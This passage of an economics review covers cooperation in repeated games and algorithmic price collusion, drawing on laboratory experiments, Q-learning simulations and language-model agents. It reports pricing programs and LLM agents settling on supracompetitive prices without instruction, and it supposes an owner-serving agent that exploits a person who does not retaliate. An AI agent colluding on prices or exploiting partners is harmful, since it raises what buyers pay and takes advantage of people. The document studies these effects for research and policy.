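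When δ falls between the two thresholds, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in a one-shot game. Above the higher threshold, cooperation is risk-dominant but still not guaranteed. In one such experiment, with a δ of 0.875, a lone cooperator lost a great deal, and only about a third of players cooperated. In another with the same δ and a much smaller loss, 86 per cent did. Bigoni and colleagues' short random games, which lasted 20 seconds on average, were also well above the higher threshold. For a player who takes a second to react, cooperation in those games becomes risk-dominant once they last four seconds on average.

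Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation becomes common only when it is worth trying even with a partner who will probably defect. For it to be worth trying in our prisoner's dilemma, the partner must be at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate when δ is at the higher bar, but only 11 per cent likely when δ is 0.9. Faster rounds raise δ and so lower the likelihood required, which is probably the main way speed helps people cooperate.

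Luck also affects whether people cooperate. People were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. Two groups with the same payoffs and the same δ could therefore end up with quite different habits.

### Larger groups and finer choices

The risk of cooperating alone grows quickly with group size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, studied groups of two to nine people in near-continuous time, with random endings after 60 seconds on average. They chose the payoffs so that the critical discount factor was the same for every group size. If only that threshold mattered, large groups would have cooperated as much as pairs.

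Average cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the session, but groups of four or more did not, and they hardly ever got everyone to cooperate at once.

Cooperating is much riskier in a group of nine than in a pair. With the paper's simplest payoffs, cooperating in a pair is worthwhile if the partner is at least 0.2 per cent likely to cooperate. In a group of nine, a single defector is enough to end cooperation, so each of the other eight must be at least 45 per cent likely to cooperate. Players saw how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, so they could punish a defector only by punishing everyone.

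In half of the sessions, Martínez-Martínez and Normann replaced the choice between two actions with a slider, so that people could cooperate partially. Cooperation fell sharply, even though players could now start small and build up from there. Only a few pairs came close to cooperating fully, because too few people were willing to raise their own level first and wait for the others to follow.

This matters for pricing because two sellers who want to collude have to settle on one of many possible prices, and each can undercut the other by a little. People would probably collude less easily in a market than the 90 per cent cooperation rates in two-action games suggest, particularly in a market with four or more sellers.

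### A partner whose plan is known

If the risk of cooperating alone were the only obstacle to cooperation, people should play almost perfectly against a partner whose plan they know. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play 24 games against a computer and told them that it followed grim trigger. The screen also showed the computer's next move before they chose their own. With these payoffs, a player should cooperate throughout if the chance of another round is above 0.5 and defect throughout if it is below.

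Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers did this in every round. In a later experiment with longer games, 3 per cent of students did. People still responded to the incentives. As the continuation probability rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the share of students who cooperated in the first round went from 10 to 76 per cent, a steeper rise than Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply for games between people. Removing the doubt about the partner seems to have helped.

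Some of the remaining mistakes are hard to explain except as confusion or inattention. More than half of the participants in both groups cooperated at least once after defecting, although the computer would never cooperate again in that game. More than half also cooperated in the first round when the continuation probability was 0.4, which was too low for cooperating to earn more on average than defecting.

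Some people also made the mistake of cooperating for a few rounds and then defecting in the round they guessed would be the last, although the game was no more likely to end then than in any other round. This mistake became more common with practice, rising among the students from 10 per cent of games in the first half of the experiment to 14 per cent in the second.

These errors make it risky to predict AI agents' behaviour from human data. A program that calculates the threshold correctly would avoid them, so it would cooperate more reliably than people when δ is high and defect more reliably when δ is low.

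### Unequal horizons

In all of these experiments, both players had the same incentive to care about the future. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, gave the two players different incentives. After each round, a separate random draw for each player determined whether that player could keep earning points in later rounds. The chance of being able to do so was 30 per cent for one player and 90 per cent for the other.

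Two outcomes of the game paid 6 to one player and 1 to the other, and anything else paid nothing. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, the players had to agree on who would get the 6. They could chat before each game. Pairs in which both players had a 90 per cent chance took turns in 91 per cent of games. Pairs with unequal chances almost never did. In 93 per cent of their games, the player with the short horizon got the 6 for the first few rounds, usually three, and the other player got it from then on.

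Both players gain from this trade. If they switch after three rounds, the player with the short horizon can expect 8.4 points and the other 46.5. If they take turns instead, starting with the player with the short horizon, they can expect 6.9 and 33.7.

Even a small difference between the players' chances improved coordination. When both had a 30 per cent chance, each badly wanted to go first, and they often failed to agree. When one had a 30 per cent chance and the other 40, the one with 30 nearly always went first.

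People can therefore find the trades over time that theory describes. But the trades were easy to keep in this game because, after the switch, the player with the short horizon still gets 1 by going along and nothing by refusing. In a prisoner's dilemma or a price agreement, that player would gain by cheating at that point, so the experiment doesn't show that people could keep such trades in those settings.

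### An AI partner

The chats in that experiment let players settle on a plan before they took any risk. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether talking also helps when the partner is an AI. Their 234 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an 80 per cent chance of another round, most of them against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. Some could not talk to it, some could chat before each game, and some could chat before every round. Another group played with a human partner and chatted before every round.

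Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds. A single conversation before the game raised this to 84 per cent, and the effect did not fade with experience. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment between people, which Anwar and Georgalos used as their model, repeated conversations had raised cooperation further because partners could repair broken agreements. There was little to repair with the AI, which cooperated at the start of at least nine games out of ten. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

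With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person, although this gap was no longer clear in the last three games. Other studies have found that people cooperate less with machines. This study can't show whether talking removed such a reluctance, because it had no group in which people played each other without chat.

People's strategies differed more between human and AI partners than their cooperation rates did. When people could chat before every round, their most common strategy with a human was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. With the AI, it was to always cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of people always cooperated with the AI, compared with 15 per cent with a human. These estimates are uncertain, because partners who rarely defect give people few chances to retaliate. But participants also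 carried out only about half of the punishments they had threatened.

A person who cooperates unconditionally does well with a partner like GPT-5.2, which rarely defected first. An agent designed to earn as much as possible for its owner could cooperate at first, learn that the person doesn't retaliate, and then start to defect. The experiment did not include such an agent.

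## Simulations with learning algorithms

A pricing program that learns by trial and error starts without the lifetime of practice in making and keeping agreements that people bring to a laboratory experiment. The folk theorem shows that patient players could sustain high prices, but not that such a program would reach them, so economists have tested this in simulations.

### How Q-learning works

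Most of these simulations use Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one number for each combination of situation and action. The number estimates what the program will earn, now and later, if it takes that action in that situation and then acts as well as it can.

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, gave pairs of Q-learning programs a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each player gets 40 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 50 and a lone cooperator 12. A program that remembers one round can face four situations, because each player either cooperated or defected last time. Its table has one number for each of the two actions in each situation, or eight in total.

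After every round, the program revises the number for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one round moves the estimate. The discount factor δ is the weight on everything the program expects to earn from the next round onward.

Suppose δ is 0.9, α is 0.15, both players keep cooperating, and the estimate for cooperating again stands at 370. The latest round gives a value of 40 + 0.9 × 370 = 373, so the estimate moves 15 per cent of the way there, to 370.45. It stops rising at 400, because 40 + 0.9 × 400 = 400. The grim-trigger calculation gives the same value for cooperating for ever, but the program reaches it without being given the payoff table or even the fact that another player exists.

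The program sometimes picks an action at random to learn about actions it doesn't currently favour. It does this almost all the time at first, then less and less often. Early on, each program therefore faces a partner that acts almost randomly, against which defection always earns more than cooperation. Both programs tend to learn to defect first, and can cooperate only if something later moves them away from defection.

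### High prices in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for this research in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learning programs set prices for slightly different products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. Each program chooses among 15 prices and remembers both firms' last prices, so it stores an estimated value for each of 15 prices after each of 225 possible price pairs, or 3,375 values in total. The programs are not told to collude and cannot communicate.

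The pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When researchers forced one program to cut its price, prices fell and then gradually climbed back, which looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness.

If threats hold these prices up, less patient programs should collude less. According to Kasberger and colleagues, Calvano and colleagues found this only when δ was fairly high. At some lower values, collusion increased as δ fell, which repeated-game theory does not explain.

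### Algorithms and people in the same dilemma

A game with only two actions makes it easier to see what the programs have learned. Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of programs on each combination of three rewards for mutual cooperation and four discount factors. Training stopped when neither program had changed its preferred actions for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at most. The researchers then compared 1,000 further rounds of play with laboratory data, including new sessions with 240 participants.

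The table shows how often the programs cooperated, followed by how often people did.

| δ | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.4% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more in all twelve cases, though four of the differences could be due to chance. Both groups responded to incentives broadly as the theory predicts.

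The programs needed much stronger incentives, however. The critical discount factor is 0.72 with a reward of 32, 0.40 with 40 and 0.08 with 48, so cooperation can be self-enforcing in every cell of the table except the top left. The stricter threshold, which allows for the risk of cooperating alone, is 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39 for the same rewards. A δ of 0.75 exceeds both thresholds when the reward is 40, yet the programs almost never cooperated in that game, while people did so 60 per cent of the time.

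Longer memory made little difference. Across all the settings Kasberger and colleagues tried, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.95 added about 43 percentage points to the programs' cooperation. Remembering two or three rounds instead of one added about one point or less.

People mostly used grim trigger and tit-for-tat. The programs hardly ever learned grim trigger. They often learned a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected, which Kasberger and colleagues had not seen described before. Two programs that follow this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the reward was 48, the share of programs that learned it rose from 56 per cent at a δ of 0.9 to 64 per cent at 0.95, which is why cooperation is lower in the 0.95 row than in the 0.9 row.

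This alternation isn't self-enforcing, because either program could also defect in the cooperative rounds and collect 50 instead of 48 every second round, without losing anything in the rounds between. High cooperation rates among learning programs therefore don't prove that threats sustain the cooperation.

### How patient are the simulated firms?

A δ of 0.95 can mean patience or impatience, depending on how long a round lasts. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that if a round takes half an hour, even a δ of 0.99 implies a yearly discount factor of about 10⁻⁷⁷. In the notation used earlier, r + h is then about 176 a year, so the firm acts as if its rivalry would last two days on average.

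Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million rounds to settle, so reading the rounds as longer makes the learning very slow. The two firms with a one-year relationship have a δ of 0.95 if they meet every 18 days, and at that pace settling would take almost 49,000 years. With hourly rounds it would still take 114 years, and a δ of 0.95 per hour would mean the firms were extremely impatient.

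Raising δ to a realistic level creates a different problem. With half-hour rounds and an r + h of 1.05, δ is 0.99994, so a steady profit is worth about 16,700 times what it brings in one round. The values in the Q-table become very large, and Frick notes that this causes numerical trouble. The gain from a single price cut is also tiny compared with them. Standard Q-learning simulations therefore don't model patient firms that reprice often. In theory, collusion would be easier for such firms to sustain, but these simulations can't show whether their software would learn to collude.

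Frick used a method that drops the discount factor and maximises long-run average profit per period. This makes the simulated firms perfectly patient, because any lasting gain outweighs a temporary loss. The method, soft actor-critic, replaces the table with neural networks. One estimates how profitable each price is, and another chooses prices. When a price turns out well, the estimates for similar prices improve too, so the program needs far fewer rounds to learn.

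In 100 simulations of Calvano and colleagues' market, prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. After 50,000 periods, the profit index averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. If each period lasted an hour, 50,000 periods would take almost six years, which is plausible for a real market, though still slow.

The profits are unimpressive. Firms that chose prices at random in this market would score about 0.40, because random prices are mostly above the competitive one. Perfect patience was not enough to get these programs close to monopoly prices.

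To look for threats, Frick stopped the learning and, for a single period, made one firm charge the most profitable price against its rival's last price. In 36 per cent of these tests, the firm gained nothing over the next 100 periods, because the rival's response cost it at least as much as it had won. This is weaker evidence of threats than it seems, because the share was 41 per cent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain from undercutting.

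The price paths in the simulations that passed the test are more convincing. When one firm cut its price, its rival charged a low price for one period, and the two then matched each other's increases until prices returned to the old level. In one simulation that Frick examined in detail, the firms returned to high prices after a small cut but stayed near the competitive price after a large one. These programs had learned something close to the punishments in repeated-game theory, though nobody had designed those punishments.

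In the tests where cheating was profitable, the gain was usually small. The median gain over all the tests was 0.003 per cent when averaged over 100 periods, which equals about 0.3 per cent of one period's profit.

With three firms, the profit index averaged about 0.25 and 30 per cent of simulations passed the test. With four firms, profits were even lower, and learned punishments took about 100,000 periods to deter a sizeable share of cheating.

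Frick also tried another modern algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. It was the fastest to reach high prices in this market, with a profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. The programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, so they were not using threats to keep prices high.

### High prices without threats

Programs with no memory can also reach high prices, even though they can't punish a price cut they don't remember. Banchio and Mantegazza explained how this happens and called the mechanism spontaneous coupling.

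Suppose that two such programs choose between a high and a low price, so each keeps only two estimates.

1. Both charge the low price and earn little, so both estimates for the low price sink. The estimates for the high price stay where they were, because a program revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged.
2. At some point the low price looks worse than the high one. Since both programs have had much the same experience, this happens to both at about the same time, and they switch together.
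3. Both now earn well, which raises their estimates for the high price.
4. Eventually one of them tries the low price at random and finds that undercutting pays. The other soon finds the same, both return to the low price, and the cycle starts again.

Buyers face high prices for part of every cycle, although in each round either firm would earn more by undercutting. Kasberger and colleagues similarly explain how programs learn to cooperate only after mutual defection. Both programs come to rate defecting poorly at about the same moment, and each then gets good results from cooperating because the other has switched too.

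Abada and Lambin offer a related explanation, that programs reach seemingly collusive prices because they explore too little. A program that stops experimenting early may never learn that a lower price would earn it more.

On either account, high prices are a mistake the programs have not yet discovered, and the critical discount factor does not affect how long those prices last. Lasting relationships could matter even more than in the theory of threats, because programs that always meet each other have all their experience in common. Timing should also matter, because the programs have to switch together.

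### Prices that change at different times

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested the effect of timing. In earlier simulations, firms changed their prices simultaneously or took turns. They gave each firm's pricing program its own Poisson clock, which goes off at unpredictable moments but at a steady average rate. Whenever one program changed its price, the other changed its own at the same moment with probability q. The share of simultaneous changes rises from practically none at q = 0 to all of them at q = 1.

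They compared three kinds of Q-learning program, which differ in what they know about the rival.

- **No information.** The program sees only its own profits. With simultaneous changes and little exploration it reached high prices, but at q = 0 prices were close to competitive.
- **The rival's average price since the program's own last change.** High prices and learned punishments appeared only when most changes were simultaneous.
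- **The rival's current price.** Profits stayed very high at every value of q, and the programs consistently punished price cuts.

The programs without information failed for the reason spontaneous coupling predicts. When both charge the low price, one that switches to the high price alone loses customers to the other and soon switches back. In one demonstration, two such programs regularly cooperated during 100,000 simultaneous changes. When Conjeaud and colleagues then put them on separate clocks, the programs ended up charging the low price most of the time.

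Programs that received only an average still charged well over the competitive price. At low values of q, their profit index was barely above that of random pricing, but random pricing itself scores about 0.4 in this market.

Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could make collusion harder by publishing average prices instead of current ones. In the theory of noisy monitoring, delaying and pooling information can help a cartel, but only because each signal is unreliable. A posted price is exact, so averaging it only hides when a rival cut its price and by how much. The suggestion also assumes that sellers can't read each other's web pages.

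The experiment varies whether the firms change prices at the same time, not how often they change them. The discount factor stays at 0.95 per price change regardless of their timing, so the results don't show what would happen if both firms sped up. The results are relevant to rules that make sellers change prices simultaneously, as Western Australia has required petrol stations to do once a day since 2001. Conjeaud and colleagues warn that such a rule could make it easier for algorithms to collude.

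### Keeping the same rival

In nearly all of these simulations, the same two programs face each other throughout. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested whether this matters. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before running the main experiment.

Arslan and colleagues had four agents sell in sixteen two-firm markets at once, with the same demand as Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table determined its prices. In half of the runs, each agent kept one rival throughout, and in the other half, the agents changed rivals at random every 50 rounds on average. Arslan and colleagues also varied whether an agent could see its rival's last prices and whether the two could exchange short messages. The messages made no difference because the agents kept sending the same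 sentence.

Keeping the same rival raised the profit index by an average of 0.27 over 8,000 rounds of training, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 0.35. The difference was positive in all twenty pairs of runs. A Q-learning program without the language model showed a similar rise of 0.31 in 25 further sets of runs.

The rise was just as large when agents could not see their rivals' prices. Retaliation was impossible in those runs, because an agent can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. Yet the index averaged 0.53 with a permanent rival and 0.23 with changing ones. Arslan and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, but all ten differences it was based on were positive.

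Buyers did worse when rivals were permanent. In the hidden-price runs without messages, consumer surplus late in training was 0.54 with permanent rivals and 0.63 with changing ones. It would be 0.72 at competitive prices and 0.33 under a single owner.

A longer simulation with the plain Q-learning program suggests that two different processes are involved. The table shows the program's profit index at the end of training.

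| | After 8,000 rounds | After a million rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices visible, same rival | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Prices visible, changing rivals | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Prices hidden, same rival | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Prices hidden, changing rivals | 0.04 | −0.09 |

When prices were visible, programs with changing rivals also eventually reached high prices, and most of them responded to price cuts in a way that looks like punishment. When prices were hidden, only programs with a permanent rival reached high prices.

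Arslan and colleagues then tried to remove the effect, mostly with the plain program. With only two agents, "changing rivals" meant meeting the same one again, and the effect disappeared, which rules out the interruptions themselves as the cause. Compared with constantly changing rivals, giving each agent a single permanent rival raised the index by 0.23, while giving each agent three permanent rivals raised it by only 0.05. Changing rivals after a quarter of the episodes lowered profits as much as changing them every time.

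These results fit spontaneous coupling but don't prove it. An agent with several rivals might instead learn the best response to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than any single settled partner's. Permanent rivals developed more similar tables than agents that never met, as coupling predicts. But with prices hidden, about half of that similarity also appeared between agents that had never met.

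Kasberger and colleagues found the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. When programs changed partners within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent unless δ was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40. The alternating strategy disappeared, and the programs that still cooperated mostly used grim trigger. Changing partners seems to eliminate cooperation except for some that is backed by a threat of punishment.

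A marketplace that assigns buyers' requests to sellers could therefore lower prices by varying which sellers compete with each other. This isn't possible where location fixes which sellers compete, as with two petrol stations on the same road.

Arslan and colleagues also ran the test on small, untrained language models from 2024. Each model read its own last 30 rounds as text and chose a price. When the text left out the rival's price, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters had a profit index of 0.46 against a permanent rival and 0.08 against a new one every round. A second set of runs gave 0.48 and 0.04, and a model twice the size gave 0.73 and 0.19.

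About half of the smaller model's gap arose because an agent with changing rivals sees a history that mixes rounds with different rivals. When Arslan and colleagues showed the model only the rounds with its current rival, its index rose from 0.04 to 0.25. Retaliation was possible in these runs because a model could in principle work out its rival's price from its own sales.

The effect doesn't appear in every model. Mistral-7B scored about 0.97 and OLMo-2-7B about 0.84, whether or not their rivals changed. When the rival's price was shown, the smaller Qwen model's rise was 0.22 in the first ten pairs of runs and 0.01 in the next ten. Which model a firm uses may matter more than how long it faces the same rival.

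### Telling threats from accidents of learning

Since Calvano and colleagues' work, the main evidence for threats has been that prices fall after a forced price cut and then recover. Arslan and colleagues show that this measure overstates retaliation. A firm that considers only the current round also lowers its price when its rival does, because that is its most profitable response. In most of their conditions with visible prices, this response accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment. The estimates of the remaining punishment were too uncertain to show whether agents punish more when they keep the same rival, and the test had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers cared about.

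Conjeaud and colleagues report Epivent and Lambin's finding that Q-learning programs "punish" price increases as well as price cuts, even when they have learned prices below the competitive level. This is another reason to doubt that the punishment is a threat that protects high prices.

A more informative test is whether cheating would be profitable. In Arslan and colleagues' hidden-price runs, agents with a permanent rival could usually have gained at once from a moderate price cut without provoking a response, so threats did not sustain those prices. But in Frick's simulations, a minority of the programs had learned punishments strong enough to deter cheating.

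If high prices come only from too little exploration, they should disappear when the programs explore more. Kasberger and colleagues raised random exploration fiftyfold, and the result depended on δ. With a reward of 40, cooperation fell from 39 to 20 per cent at a δ of 0.9, but rose from 55 to 85 per cent at a δ of 0.95, slightly above the human rate. In the games that favour cooperation most, the alternating strategy became rarer. The most common strategy became one that cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the last round, which can be self-enforcing.

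This is the best evidence that both sides of the dispute are partly right. Exploration removed much of the accidental cooperation but strengthened cooperation where the players were patient and had a lot to gain. It also made the programs respond more sharply to δ, as the theory of threats predicts. They still cooperated less than the theory allows. With a reward of 32 and a δ of 0.95, 92 per cent of the programs with the most exploration always defected.

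Results are similarly mixed when the learning rule changes. After each round, some programs use a model of demand to work out what every price would have earned, and update all their estimates. They can't get stuck with an outdated estimate for a price they haven't charged, so coupling should not occur. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the prices of such programs usually fall to the competitive level, and in Arslan and colleagues' simulations, having a permanent rival no longer raised prices. But some of Frick's neural networks, which also revise many estimates at once, still learned to punish.

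Buyers pay the same high price whatever its cause, but the cause affects how long the price is likely to last. A firm that is merely coupled to its rival could earn more by undercutting, and its owner might discover this with a simple trial. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue, according to Frick, that firms would not keep using algorithms that forgo such profits. High prices that result from coupling are therefore probably less durable than those supported by threats, at least where owners test their software.

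The two causes also need different remedies. Arslan and colleagues note that the economist Joseph Harrington's proposed ban on algorithms that reward and punish their rivals would not cover programs that can't see rivals' prices. An audit that looks for profitable price cuts that a firm didn't make would catch most of the high prices in their hidden-price runs. It would miss prices that a credible threat supports, because no cut from those prices is profitable once the rival responds.

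## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike a Q-learning program, which has to learn a game by trial and error, a large language model can read a description of the game before its first move. Its training text also includes textbook accounts of price wars and the prisoner's dilemma. If the description gives the chance of another round, the model could in principle work out at once whether cooperation is the better strategy. Researchers have tested whether models do this, and a few have also tried to measure how patient models are without telling them how patient to be.

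### How patient are the models?

Economists usually measure patience by offering a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Someone who finds $80 today and $100 in a year equally attractive has a yearly discount factor of 0.8, or a discount rate r of about 0.22. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies this method to a language model. The model chooses between two options that differ in reward and delay, and the researchers look for a discount function that fits its choices. They also check whether the function holds across contexts, because otherwise it wouldn't predict much.

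Early models looked very impatient. Goli and Singh found in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier reward regardless of its size. GPT-4 would wait for a large enough premium but still discounted the future much more steeply than people do. Both were more patient when the questions were in German or Mandarin, which suggested that their answers depended heavily on the wording.

Discount rates have been hard to identify at all in more recent tests. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models choices such as $35 to $80 soon or about $85 later. An agent with a stable discount rate, high or low, should wait more often when the premium is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models, and several versions that reason step by step before answering, did not show this pattern, so a discount rate fitted to their choices has no clear meaning.

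In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a study for the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred a language model's patience from its decisions in a simulated job search. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and a job offer at a random wage each day. It can accept the offer and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse it and get the benefit and a new offer the next day. The worker also has a fixed chance of dying each day.

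A simplified version shows how to infer a discount factor, δ, from such choices. Suppose the benefit is $50 and each offer is equally likely to be $60 or $100. A worker who turns down $60 loses $10 today. From tomorrow, a randomly drawn job would pay $80 on average, $20 a day more than the job refused. Waiting is worthwhile if 20 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which means δ ≥ 1/3. A model acts as if its δ were above 1/3 if it refuses the $60 job, and below 1/3 if it accepts. This δ combines impatience with the risk of death.

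Cook and colleagues studied ten open-weight models: Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They used the two Llama models, which were the largest, only in some exercises. For each scenario, they checked whether a model refused every wage below the benefit, whether it switched from refusing to accepting at a clear wage, and whether some discount factor could explain that switching point. They also varied the benefit, the wages and the risk of death to see whether the implied discount factor stayed the same.

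It often did not. In a separate game where the models divided a sum of money, they fairly consistently chose equal splits. Cook and colleagues found that the job-search choices were harder to reconcile with any fixed preference, and that the patience implied by those choices changed more easily. They report stable discounting under tightly controlled prompts, so much of the instability probably comes from changes in the scenario. The basic prompt told the models to maximise lifetime income. A model that followed this exactly would discount the future only for the risk of death, so any further impatience must come from the model's own habits or from mistakes.

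Researchers can also deliberately change a model's patience through the prompt. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's choices change between a prompt that stresses the future and one that stresses the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose the later rewards when the prompt stressed the future. They adjusted their choices only partly to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for. The models that handled the task correctly also tended to favour later rewards when they chose for themselves as AI decision-makers, unlike the GPT models of 2023.

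Patience in this sense is different from the ability to complete long tasks. An agent that can work on a piece of software for a whole day may still prefer a small profit today to a larger one next year.

The discount factor that developers use in training need not match a language model's patience. For a Q-learning program the two are the same, because the program learns in the game it will play. But developers train language models mostly on other tasks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned partly through a method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. A discount factor in that kind of training would apply to steps within a task, and it need not carry over to how the model weighs next month's sales.

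### Stating the chance of another round

Most experiments avoid having to measure patience by telling the models how likely the game is to continue. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and, in one tournament, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic. Strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase, and low scorers could die out.

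After each round, the match continued with a probability of 90, 75 or 25 per cent, depending on the tournament. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give a critical discount factor of 0.5, or 0.6 if we allow for the risk of cooperating alone. The two higher probabilities are above both thresholds, and 25 per cent is below both. Theory therefore predicts little difference in cooperation between 90 and 75 per cent, and a collapse at 25 per cent.

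The developers' models differed more than this theory allows. Gemini adapted to the conditions, exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where it badly hurt their results, and they died out in one tournament. Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation after a defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck probably affected which strategies survived.

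The models also explained each move and often discussed the time horizon, but they did not always reason about it well. In a match with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that "I should prioritize maximizing my points in the short term" and defected. Its opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. Against that strategy, returning to cooperation earns more than defecting when the chance of another round is 75 per cent, though Gemini couldn't be certain which strategy its opponent was using.

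Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, looked at the models' plans instead of the results of particular matches. They called the two actions L and R to make the game harder to recognise. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows what happened when they raised the stated chance of stopping after each round from 1 per cent to 10, 20 and 50 per cent.

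| Model | Response to a higher chance of stopping |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None (it used grim trigger throughout) |
| GPT-4o | No steady trend |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation |
| GPT-5 | Cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection |

Ignoring the stopping probability isn't necessarily a mistake in this experiment. Even a 50 per cent chance of stopping leaves δ at exactly the critical value of 0.5, so grim trigger was self-enforcing in every version and Llama had no strategic reason to change its play. No version tested δ below 0.5, where cooperation can't be an equilibrium. Some did test δ below 0.6, where people usually stop cooperating, and most of the models kept cooperating there.

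Claude's plan, a strategy known as Forgiver, was a mistake. It defects after being exploited but cooperates again after mutual defection, so an opponent that always defects earns 5 and 1 in turn. Without discounting, this averages 3, the same as steady cooperation. With any discounting, the opponent does better by always defecting, because the 5 comes first. If the game has a 50 per cent chance of stopping after each round, the opponent averages about 3.67 per round.

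The models responded more to the payoffs. In another set of tests, each player got 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 + x and a lone cooperator got nothing. The critical discount factor in this game is x/10. As x rose from 0 to 10, Gemini and GPT-4o moved to less forgiving strategies, and GPT-5 went from Forgiver to almost constant defection. Claude again barely changed. Llama's cooperation rose and fell without a consistent pattern.

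### Known endings and single sentences

Pal and colleagues also had every pair of models play ten rounds. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, all the models cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, every model except GPT-5 still did. GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of each game, then defected.

Four of the five models missed an easy gain by cooperating in the last round, when defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. GPT-5 defected in the last round but did not reason backwards from there to earlier rounds. People in laboratory experiments also cooperated until close to a known ending. An announced end date would probably not have broken up an agreement between any two of these models, although a model that reasoned further back might behave differently.

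Adding one sentence to the prompt had a much larger effect than changing the stopping probability. The original prompt already told the models that their final reward was their total points. When Pal and colleagues also told each model to maximise its own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. An instruction to exploit the other agent made all five models defect nearly every time, while a request to think about fair outcomes made all of them forgiving.

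An agent that was already calculating how to earn the most points would have had no reason to act differently when told to do that. The first of these instructions seems to have changed which kind of player the models imitated.

### Sellers with a discount factor in the prompt

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer were the first to show that pricing agents built on language models, in their case mainly GPT-4, can settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), these prices may emerge faster than with reinforcement learning. The wording of the prompt affected how high prices went, but they stayed above the competitive level, even when products differed in quality or demand was random.

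Keppo and colleagues then varied the agents' patience. They used Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, with a cost of 1, a competitive price of about 1.47 for two sellers and a monopoly price of about 1.92. Their main agent was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that anyone can download. In each round, it received its cost, a discount factor, its earlier plan and up to 100 rounds of prices, sales and profits, but not the demand function. It then chose a price, explained its choice and wrote a plan for later rounds.

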